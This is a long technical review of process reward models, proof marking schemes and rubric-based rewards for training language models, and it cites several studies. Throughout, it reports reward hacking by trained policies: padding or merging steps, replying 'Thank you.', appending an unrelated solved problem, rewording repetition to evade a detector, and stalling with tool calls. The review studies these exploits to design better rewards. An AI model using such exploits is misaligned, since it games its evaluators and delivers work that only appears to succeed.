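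Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is. They label the solution up to each step rather than the step alone, because steps after an error inherit it and it's unclear what it would mean for them to be correct. Their main analysis excludes solutions that correct their own mistakes, which can end correctly despite a bad step.

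### A wrong solution with a positive total

In standard reinforcement learning, the value of a step is its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, with later rewards often counting for less. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a policy could raise its total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. It proposed two fixes. One caps high rewards so that most steps earn nothing and only poor steps lose points. The other uses the difference between the rewards of adjacent steps, so that most terms cancel in the sum and extra steps can't keep raising the total.

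In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that the sum itself is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their example is a nine-step solution from a training run. The first three steps are thinking about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it. The PRM correctly gives negative scores to the four wrong steps. Each value in the table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages a step, leaving out the comparison with other solutions. The last two columns show Cheng and colleagues' proposed alternative.

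| Step | PRM score | Value, sum | Value, minimum | Value, softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
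| 8, solving (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The solution fails, but its scores add up to +2.54. Training on this sum makes the three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that are correct. The policy would have earned more, 2.71, if it had stopped after step 3.

Cheng and colleagues give an example of the result. Asked to add the reciprocals of $\cos^2 10^\circ$, $\sin^2 20^\circ$ and $\sin^2 40^\circ$, a trained policy wrote seven neatly headed steps. Each step is reasonable advice. The policy suggests rewriting the terms with trigonometric identities, looking for relationships between the angles, and finally adding the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but it never gives that value, which is 12.

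### Valuing a solution by its worst step

When researchers use a PRM to choose the best of several finished solutions, they typically rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues train the policy to maximise the same quantity, $\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, where $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the value of step $t$ becomes

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

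Steps before the worst one share its score because they led the policy to it. Steps after it get zero because they no longer affect the minimum.

Most training code adds rewards, so Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores first and leave the rest of the code alone:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

The fractions are weights that add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. In this limit, the rescaled scores from step $t$ onwards add up to $r_w$ if the worst step is among them and to 0 if it came earlier, which matches the formula for $G_t$.

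The last column of the table uses $\tau = 1$. All nine steps now have negative values, and step 5, which contains the first error, has the lowest. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$, which approximates a true minimum much more closely. In this example, it would give −0.66 to the first five steps, −0.58 to the next two and values near zero to the last two.

A true minimum may be too strict for learning. Jia and colleagues use the same kind of weighting for another purpose, training a PRM when they know only whether the final answer is right. They first tried the strict worst-step rule, and the PRM learned to give a meaningful score only at the last step. That score could predict whether the whole solution was wrong, but it didn't locate the error. Cheng and colleagues also report better results with $\tau = 0.1$ (45.6 percent on average) than with 0.01 or 1 (42.8 percent each). But all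 five benchmark scores averaged to get 45.6 are identical to those they list for a different run, so that comparison may contain a mistake.

Like all-must-hold scoring, the minimum is sensitive to false alarms, because one wrongly rejected step gives a flawless solution a low score. The PRM in *Stop Summation* scored 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, so it probably makes mistakes often.

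### Summing and the minimum in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three small open models on about 8,000 competition-style problems. One version used only the PRM. Another used only verifiable rewards, which pay 1 if the final answer matches the known one. A third used the PRM throughout and added verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems. The scores are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and both PRM columns use the minimum:

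| Policy | Untrained | Verifiable rewards | PRM | PRM and 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When they summed the scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30 percent, well below its untrained score. Adding verifiable rewards for 10 percent of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. This is strong evidence against summing, because taking the minimum worked with the same PRM.

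Training with the minimum also took about 30 percent as many training steps as training with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. This may be because verifiable rewards are all zero when every attempt at a problem fails, while the lowest step scores of those attempts can still differ.

The combined reward averaged 53.3 percent, but almost all of its lead over the PRM alone comes from AMC23, a small competition benchmark where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.0 percent with the combined reward and 45.4 percent with the PRM alone. The other two models gained 2 and 3 points on average, so the verifiable rewards probably help accuracy a little, but they do more to stop the policy from exploiting the PRM.

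### Answers that stop before they can go wrong

With the PRM alone, even the minimum eventually failed. Around training step 270, the PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the policy had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. They explain that the PRM scores each step using only the question and the steps so far, so it can't account for the response ending there. A polite opening scores well because it contains no mathematical error.

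Taking the minimum adds to this problem because an extra step can lower it but never raise it, so the safest solution is one that ends before attempting anything difficult. In the nine-step example, stopping after the thinking steps would raise the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits the minimum with preventing policies from thinking without solving. This is true of how it divides credit within a solution, because it doesn't encourage the opening steps of a failed attempt. But if the policy produces only thinking steps, the minimum rewards that answer more than a real attempt with one mistake.

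Scoring a biography by the share of its claims that are true has a similar problem, because neither score accounts for omissions. Verifiable rewards catch a missing result, since an answer without one can't match the known answer. When 800 of the 8,000 problems had verifiable rewards, training with the minimum was about as stable as training with verifiable rewards alone.

Training could still collapse when the process rewards counted for more, as it did at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled them in one run with Qwen2.5-7B. A few steps earlier, the policy had begun to write long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The verifier rewarded the right answer, and the PRM didn't penalize the repetition, which its training data hadn't covered. The researchers then gave repetitive solutions no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words,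 which their detector missed.

A different PRM can reduce reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one without human labels or known answers, using a language model's own estimates of where the first error lies. Policies exploited it less often and less severely than a PRM trained on labelled steps, but some reward hacking remained.

### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues use a PRM that writes a short explanation and verdict for each step, followed by a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared several ways of using these verdicts. The whole-solution verdict alone worked well, with an average accuracy of 41.1 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for training on known answers. The worst method also paid for the share of correct steps:

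$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution. Even with the division by $n$, a policy can increase its reward by adding correct steps to dilute its errors. A failed solution with 8 correct steps out of 10 earns 0.32, and adding 10 trivial correct steps raises that to 0.36. If all 16 solutions to a problem fail, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and GRPO turns even small differences into full-sized advantages.

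The policy learned to pad its solutions. Early in training, it took 19 steps to find all number bases $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and later it took 39. The early solution converted the two numbers to base 10 in two steps, while the later one spent several steps announcing the notation, considering each number and simplifying it. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70. If the score were the minimum over the steps, this padding wouldn't raise it, because adding a correct step never raises the minimum.

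Another method had the opposite effect, and during training the policy began to put its whole solution into one step. The method gives each correct step a reward of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution, then compares every step with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose 15 solutions have ten correct steps each, and a sixteenth puts the same correct work into a single step. Each step in the first 15 earns 0.1 and the single step earns 1, while the average is about 0.106. The single-step solution therefore gets a large positive advantage, and the steps in the other 15 fall slightly below average.

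Cheng and colleagues also ran into step merging, even though they used the minimum. In an early version, they subtracted the average step score of the other solutions once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a one-step solution loses 0.1 and a ten-step solution loses 1.0, even if both have the same minimum. Their PRM treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines.

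In one such solution, the policy had to find the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It placed two corners 32 apart instead of 34, and answered $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. Because the whole solution was a single step, the PRM could no longer show where the mistake was. The researchers fixed the bias by averaging per token, with the maximum answer length as the divisor, so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

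### Exploits that fool the scorer

Some exploits depend on wrong verdicts rather than on how training combines verdicts. Rahman and colleagues at first accepted answers in any format. Their policy learned to attempt the given problem, then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it had to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204, but the policy gave 2.5 and then multiplied a small matrix by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The PRM awarded the full reward of 1.0. Benchmark accuracy fell almost to zero.

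The reward was a single verdict on the whole answer, so no scores were added together. The remedy was a format check that allows one final answer and nothing after it.

A PRM can also give a high score to a step that is plainly impossible. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a solution that requires $5 \le x \le -5$. No number satisfies this, but the PRM scores the step 0.973. Taking the minimum step score doesn't catch the error, because the wrong step scores high. Song and colleagues instead try to find and correct for features inside the PRM, such as familiar phrasing, that raise its scores without improving the reasoning.

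To separate the two kinds of exploit, we can ask which of them would still pay if the PRM judged every step perfectly:

| Exploit | Still pays with perfect step scores? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking without solving | Yes | Checking the final answer |
| Splitting work into trivial steps | Yes, under a sum or an average | The minimum |
| Merging everything into one step | Yes, if the calculation favours fewer steps | A comparison that ignores the number of steps |
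| Replying "Thank you." | Yes, if the PRM checks only for errors so far | Checking the final answer |
| Adding an already solved problem | No | A format check |
| Stating an impossible condition | No | A better PRM |

When Rahman and colleagues tried a method that ignores steps whose verdict disagrees with the result of the whole solution, the number of steps grew again. This time, long solutions scored well because the process reward model judged them inaccurately and marked few of their steps as wrong.

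### Phasing out the process reward

Step rewards can still be useful early in training, when a policy rarely gets the whole task right. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested whether a policy could learn from step rewards first and then do without them. They trained Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that edits film trailers. The agent chooses shots, orders them, trims them, or adds sound and transitions. It has up to 100 turns to inspect the material and deliver a result.

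One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave each turn −1, 0 or +1, averaged over three votes. New relevant information, a verified correction or a real improvement to the edit earned +1. The final result got a separate outcome score from a program, another model or both, depending on the task. The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares the outcome with those of other attempts and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in those attempts. Unlike the sum in *Stop Summation*, this doesn't add up the rewards of later turns. But a useful-looking turn still earns credit whether or not the agent delivers anything.

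With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, process rewards kept rising, but outcome scores fell after about 30 of the 50 updates. The agent went on inspecting frames and calling tools until it ran out of budget:

| Training reward | Outcome score | Score on sound and transitions | Attempts cut off | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
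| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Outcome and process, weight phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

The process reward helps explain this. At turn 60, it compares only the attempts that are still running, so it never compares finishing with continuing. The judge's rule against repetition also applied only when the command and output were the same three turns in a row, which an agent can avoid by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

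For the last row, Zhao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for 20 updates, then lowered it to zero by update 30:

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \quad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

By update 25, the weight had already fallen to 0.06. The agent kept some habits it had learned from the process reward. It looked at 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 after training on the outcome alone, but it usually completed the task.

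Most of the gain over outcome-only training came on tasks that involve adding sound and transitions, the longest type. Even a fixed process reward helped there. On the other three types, the phased version did about as well as outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix more good and bad turns, so a single outcome score gives the policy less guidance about which to repeat. In the untrained agent's attempts at these tasks, 17 percent of turns were helpful and 36 percent were harmful. On the other types, at most 12 percent were harmful.

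The result is promising but comes from one training run per method. The researchers also saw the fixed-weight run go wrong before they chose when to phase out the reward, and a team with a new task wouldn't know the right moment in advance.

Phasing out step rewards also requires an outcome score good enough to train on alone. In mathematics, a known answer provides one, but the sound and transition tasks had only another set of weighted criteria. To limit how much high scores on some criteria can make up for zeros on others in these tasks, Zhao and colleagues multiply the weighted average by 0.75 once for each criterion that scores zero. In the part of the score that doesn't use the original trailer, dialogue has a weight of 0.32. An edit that gets zero for dialogue and full marks for everything else scores $0.68 \times 0.75 = 0.51$ on that part.

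## Partial marks for proofs that do not prove the theorem

In the step-by-step training runs, a known final answer limited how far a policy could exploit the scores. A problem that asks for a proof often has no such answer, so someone has to read the argument. Competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) grade proofs with a marking scheme, which divides seven points among the stages of a solution, and researchers now use such schemes to train language models. A marking scheme is a rubric whose criteria depend heavily on each other, because the value of a lemma, or intermediate result, comes from its place in an argument that reaches the conclusion.

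### A proof with its middle missing

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, give the marking scheme for a problem in which a sequence starts with $a_1 = 1$ and continues with $a_{n+1} = d(a_n) + c$, where $c$ is a fixed positive whole number and $d(m)$ is the number of divisors of $m$. For $c = 2$ the sequence is 1, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5 and so on. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually cycles for every $c$.

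A short proof starts from the inequality $d(m) \le m/2 + 1$, which holds because no divisor of $m$ lies between $m/2$ and $m$. Hence $a_{n+1} \le a_n/2 + 1 + c$. The first term is 1, and whenever a term is at most $2c+2$, the next is too, so the sequence never exceeds $2c+2$. It can take only finitely many values, so some value must repeat. Each term determines the next, so the sequence cycles from there.

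The scheme gives 1 point for the inequality, 4 for showing that the sequence is bounded, and 2 for the ending. Suppose an answer states the inequality, claims without argument that the sequence is bounded, and finishes correctly. Adding its points gives 3 out of 7. But the ending works for any bounded sequence in which each term determines the next, so it says nothing about this one until the answer has shown that the sequence is bounded. The scheme has a clause for this case, which gives no credit for deducing the cycle from a bound that the answer hasn't proved:

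| Answer | Inequality | Bound | Ending | Plain sum | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Bound proved, ending missing | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bound only claimed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the other answers in a GRPO group average 2 points, training on the plain sum makes the broken proof more likely, and adding the clause makes it less likely. The broken proof keeps one point for the inequality even with the clause, because an answer only has to "state or prove" it.

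### What experts disliked about generated schemes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had already met this problem in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and had three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) write a proof for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts used them as a guide to grade the 435 proofs. Even the strongest models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30 percent of the problems, so it matters a great deal how incomplete proofs are valued.

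The experts also reviewed draft schemes, many of which gave credit "merely for stating a lemma, definition, or formula", without requiring a proof or any sign of why it mattered. They called this the most significant issue to fix. They also noted that adding points up to 7 doesn't match the contest schemes they could find.

One human-written scheme is for a problem about whether infinitely many whole numbers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. It lists three kinds of partial progress, worth 1, 1 and 2 points, but graders can't add them together. A complete solution earns 7, and one with a small flaw loses a point or two. An answer without the central construction therefore can't earn more than 2, however many correct remarks it contains. This is close to all-must-hold scoring, except that it gives a little credit for a good start.

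Ma and colleagues revised their instructions after this feedback, and their experts judged about 85 percent of the final schemes reasonable. They then compared six models as graders. The table gives the average error in points and the bias, which is positive if a model is too generous:

| Grader | Error, no scheme | Bias, no scheme | Error, with scheme | Bias, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | +0.92 | 1.07 | −0.38 |
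| GPT-5 | 1.71 | +1.03 | 1.02 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | +1.50 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | +1.57 | 1.23 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | +2.58 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | +2.61 | 1.83 | +1.00 |

A marking scheme with imperfect points is still much better than none. Without one, every model scored proofs too high, and o3's scores were most inflated for the worst proofs. It gave one Putnam proof 7 points, but only 1 when it had the scheme and a reference solution, because it then detected that a key inequality fails.

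Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both aids and is off by 0.93 points on average. It still gives too much credit to proofs whose sections and lemmas mirror the scheme but whose central claim is false. It can also give too little credit, by failing a proof on several checkpoints for a single flaw and then deducting points for the same flaw. This sometimes takes a half-finished proof down to zero.

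### Rules that tie the points together

These graders read the scheme and the whole proof together and return one number, as in whole-list scoring, so the designer can describe dependencies in words instead of building them into a formula. Ma and colleagues' instructions contain three such rules. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues copy them into one of their grading prompts in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), and Qu and colleagues train with a stricter version.

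One rule gives credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. This addresses only half of the experts' complaint, because a lemma can have a flawless proof and still not help prove the theorem. The rule can also conflict with the marking scheme. In the divisor problem, the grader's general instructions require a justification for the inequality, but the scheme explicitly waives it.

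Another rule prevents double credit. If two items fill the same logical gap, the grader awards only the larger. The instructions for writing schemes extend this to whole solution methods, or chains. A proof gets the points of its best chain $k$,

$$s = \max_k \sum_{j \in \text{chain } k} w_j\, c_j$$

and never a total across chains. A geometry scheme from Qu and colleagues shows why this matters. The problem defines a point $P$ from another point $O$ inside a triangle, and asks for a proof that four other points lie on a circle. Both chains in the scheme give 4 points for establishing how $P$ relates to $O$ and 3 for the circle. An answer that proves only the relation would collect $4 + 4 = 8$ points under a plain sum, more than full marks, without a word about the circle. Taking the larger leaves it with 4.

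Taking the maximum score across methods suits proofs because a second method is redundant. But under the same rule, the itinerary with both the 9:00 train and the 9:00 flight would score as well as one with only the train or only the flight. For two proofs that contradict each other, the instructions suggest a separate deduction, such as a cap of 5 out of 7.

The last rule covers valid methods that the scheme doesn't include. The grader matches each step to the checkpoint with the same logical role and awards those points. Without this rule, a rubric built from one solution penalises every other solution. Partial results are harder to match to checkpoints. For one problem, the generated schemes gave points for steps in the official solution, while the human scheme gave points for how strong a bound the answer had proved.

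Weaker graders seem to handle this freedom badly. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 did best with the flexible instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme strictly. Qu and colleagues found the same with GPT-OSS-20B, the small model they used as the judge in training. When its scores were taken relative to other answers to the same problem and compared with human ones, the error was 1.43 points with flexible instructions and 1.21 with strict ones. Under the strict instructions, the grader must still credit other valid methods, but it must also penalise any omitted step of the scheme, and a proof by another method will usually omit some.

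None of the three studies tested the rules one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Marking schemes also differ in how well they preserve the dependencies between steps. In the divisor problem, the ending earns no marks if the middle is unproved. In the geometry problem, an answer that assumes the relation between $P$ and $O$ and then finishes correctly has its score capped at 3, the full value of the ending.

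### Whether to drop partial credit

A grader could avoid giving points to fragments by passing complete proofs and failing the rest. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with partial credit by having graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs chosen by ProofGrader, which awards partial credit, an average score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a pass-or-fail grader. Always choosing the best proof would have scored 4.62. But ProofGrader also had the marking scheme, a reference solution and five runs, so partial credit may not explain the whole gap.

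Mahdavi and colleagues made a more even comparison on the same problems and on a second set. They used two open models and averaged 32 judgements per proof for both pass-or-fail grading and graded scores. Graded scores had no consistent advantage for finding a correct proof, though the proofs selected with them had higher average marks. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof to find. The researchers conclude that graded scores work better for picking the best incorrect proof, but caution that a single problem changes the accuracy by more than 3 points. Averaging also makes pass-or-fail grading less coarse, because a proof that passes 20 times out of 32 ranks above one that passes 5 times.

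In training, dropping partial marks can also leave GRPO with no learning signal when every attempt fails, as in the palace example. Requiring every step to pass can also cause more correct proofs to be rejected. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge proofs step by step and accept only those without a rejected step. Of the accepted proofs, 89 percent were correct, up from 74 percent when it judged each proof as a whole. But it accepted only 36 percent of the correct proofs, down from 79 percent. If a group contains two correct proofs and the errors are independent, the step-by-step method would reject both about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the whole-proof method.

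A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't help if the judge overlooks the gap. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. One of these proofs gives the right final answer and handles the odd exponents correctly, but it also has to show that a certain sum is divisible by $n+1$ for every even exponent. To do this, it counts arrangements around a polygon and gets a total that is too large by a factor of exactly $n+1$, so the divisibility it claims to prove comes from the miscount.

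### Training on proof grades

Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,000 olympiad problems. The model first imitated proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, which is about 170 times its size. It then trained with GRPO, writing 16 proofs per problem. GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers chose graded marks so the model would learn from partial progress, but they didn't train a pass-or-fail version for comparison.

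The first two benchmarks in the table consist of proofs graded by Gemini 3 Pro, and the scores are percentages of the available points. The third has problems with a known final answer.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| Same, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
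| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

These are strong results for such a small model, though almost all of the single-attempt gain on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation. The 10-point rise on IMO-AnswerBench after reinforcement learning is the most reassuring result, because a proof fragment gets no marks there. But part of that rise may come from the model learning to finish its answers. After imitation, it often rambled until it ran out of space, and early in reinforcement learning around 60 percent of its attempts hit the length limit.

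An experienced evaluator compared a sample of the trained model's proofs with the automatic grades and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator and the grades disagreed substantially on only one problem, where the evaluator rejected a long calculation with an algebraic error. This comparison tested only whether the grades were right under the scheme, so the policy could still have learned to collect partial marks. The averages can't show whether it did, since a model with full marks on 40 percent of problems has the same average as one with 2.8 points on every problem. Reporting the share of complete proofs alongside the average during training would have distinguished these two cases.

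### Quality counts only among correct answers

Where a final answer is known, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, use it to decide which solutions can earn credit for quality. A judge gives each whole solution 1 for complete reasoning, 0.5 for small gaps or errors, and 0 for fatal flaws. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

The first term compares the correctness of the final answer (1 or 0) across the whole group. The second compares quality scores among the correct answers only and is zero for wrong ones, so looking careful doesn't raise a wrong answer's score. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong, two are correct and rigorous, and two are correct with gaps. The rigorous ones get +2, the ones with gaps get 0, and the wrong ones get −1.

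With Qwen2.5-7B, this reached 51.3 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 46.3 percent for training on correctness alone. Replacing the quality scores with random ones made the model worse than training on correctness alone, so the judge's scores contributed to the gain. Multiplying correctness by quality reached only 46.7 percent. When all eight answers are correct, the sum and the product give the same advantages, so the difference must come from mixed groups, where the sum gives quality more weight.

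In larger groups, that extra weight could give a correct answer a lower advantage than a wrong one. This never happens with eight answers. But if 11 of 16 answers are correct and only one of those has gaps, the one with gaps gets an advantage of about −2.5, while the wrong answers get −1.5.

Tan and colleagues measured exploitation of the quality score. When they trained a policy on that score alone, its accuracy first rose to 44.0 percent. Its solutions then grew longer, and late in training its accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps while the reward climbed to its maximum. When asked for all positive integers $n$ for which $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$, the policy began sensibly in all three samples but then switched to the same unrelated exercise about two perpendicular vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2.

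The policy was exploiting a judge that overrated tidy work, since a careful reader would have given those solutions 0. The judge gave each solution a single overall mark, so the policy couldn't earn points for separate checkpoints, and every training problem had a final answer to check. PAPO therefore can't show how a policy would treat the three points available for a divisor proof that is missing its middle, and its safeguard can't be used on a problem that asks only for a proof.

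## Rewards computed from the whole set of verdicts

Tan and colleagues scored the quality of mathematical solutions by having a judge read each solution in full and give it one mark. Whole-list scoring does the same with a rubric, with the judge giving one mark for the whole list of criteria. It is the simplest of several designs that let the value of one verdict depend on the others, or at least stop rewarding each criterion separately.

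### One rating for the whole list

A single rating could separate two answers that tie when the sodium bicarbonate rubric is scored as a weighted sum. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use, an answer loses 1.0 point for missing an Essential criterion, the same as for missing one Important criterion (0.7) and one Optional criterion (0.3). An answer that recommends 400 mEq therefore earns 0.81, and so does an answer that recommends the correct 150 mEq but doesn't show the arithmetic or interpret the base deficit. Only the 400 mEq answer is dangerous, and a judge that reads the whole list can take that into account in its rating.

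The instructions do little to encourage this. They tell the judge to consider the criteria holistically, but the only guidance on how is that an answer violating several criteria should score lower and one satisfying all of them should score higher, which is close to counting. A judge that followed this guidance literally would also give a high rating to an answer that meets every criterion but contradicts itself.

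Even so, whole-list scoring gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Whole-list scoring beat training on a 1-to-10 rating from a judge without a rubric by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but sometimes "brittle", and leave the choice to the practitioner.

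A separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts shows where the advantage over an ordinary rating comes from:

| What the judge rates the answer against | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2. The importance of each criterion mattered little in a test of rubric design. Removing the labels Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the Pitfall criteria didn't change it.

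These results are little evidence of whether the answers work as a whole. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader of the HealthBench answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies learn to exploit this judge. GPQA-Diamond avoids that problem, but it tests only whether the policy picks the right option. The clinical study is better evidence because it kept the wording of the criteria the same. In that study, whole-list scoring recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 lost points of appropriateness.

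This kind of reward is coarser and less transparent than a weighted sum. A group of 16 answers can receive at most ten different ratings, so some must tie, whereas the weighted sum of the seven bicarbonate criteria has 34 possible values. A developer who sees the policy getting worse also can't trace the problem to a line of the rubric.

Whole-list scoring also depends on the judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges, and the policies scored 25.0 to 27.9 percent with a rubric and 22.0 to 25.4 percent without one, so the choice of judge mattered slightly less with a rubric. Larger judges didn't always produce better policies, since a 7-billion-parameter model led to a better policy than a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. It is unclear how often any of these judges detects conflicts between parts of an answer. In the tests with reordered stories,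 judges that read the whole text did only moderately better than chance.

### A rubric score plus a separate rating

A designer can keep the separate marks and add a rating of the whole answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* combines a rubric score $s_r$ with a global score $s_g$, which comes from a judge that sees the prompt and the answer but no rubric. Both lie between 0 and 1:

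$$r = \frac{s_r + \alpha\, s_g}{1+\alpha}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 1 when the method ranks finished answers. If a prompt has requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, the method adds the share of checks passed to the sum as a third term.

The combination ranked answers on RewardBench v2 better than either of its parts. Compared with the rubric alone, it gained 13.9 points on following precise instructions, 10.3 on factuality and 8.1 on safety, but only 3.3 on mathematics. If the global score mainly caught broken links between steps, mathematics should have gained a lot. Much of the improvement probably comes from catching missing criteria and judge errors instead.

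Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When a weaker model wrote the rubrics, the score from the rubric alone fell by 2.0 points, but the score from the full reward, which includes the program checks, fell by only 0.6. The other parts of the reward evidently cover some of what a poor rubric misses.

Combining the global score with the rubric can help even without a good judge. With the older Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the global score alone reached 66.3 and the rubric alone reached 72.2, while together they reached 76.5. Adding the rubric helped more with this judge than with the stronger one.

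In training, the global score did much less. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter policy on two tests of instruction following and writing:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Global score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

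Adding the global score to the rubric gained 1.0 and 0.5 points, about as much as the scores varied between runs, and the program checks added more.

The training schedule may be one reason. The researchers start with $\alpha = 1$ and lower it steadily to zero over 800 steps, roughly the length of a training run. On a prompt without program checks, the global score makes up half of the reward at the start, a third at the midpoint and nothing at the end. They reason that early answers differ a lot in overall quality, while later ones differ mainly in details. But in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality fell while the rubric score rose, so a global score would be most needed at the end of training. The film-trailer agents did best with the reverse schedule, which phased out credit for individual steps and kept the outcome score. The researchers didn't compare lowering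 $\alpha$ with keeping it constant.

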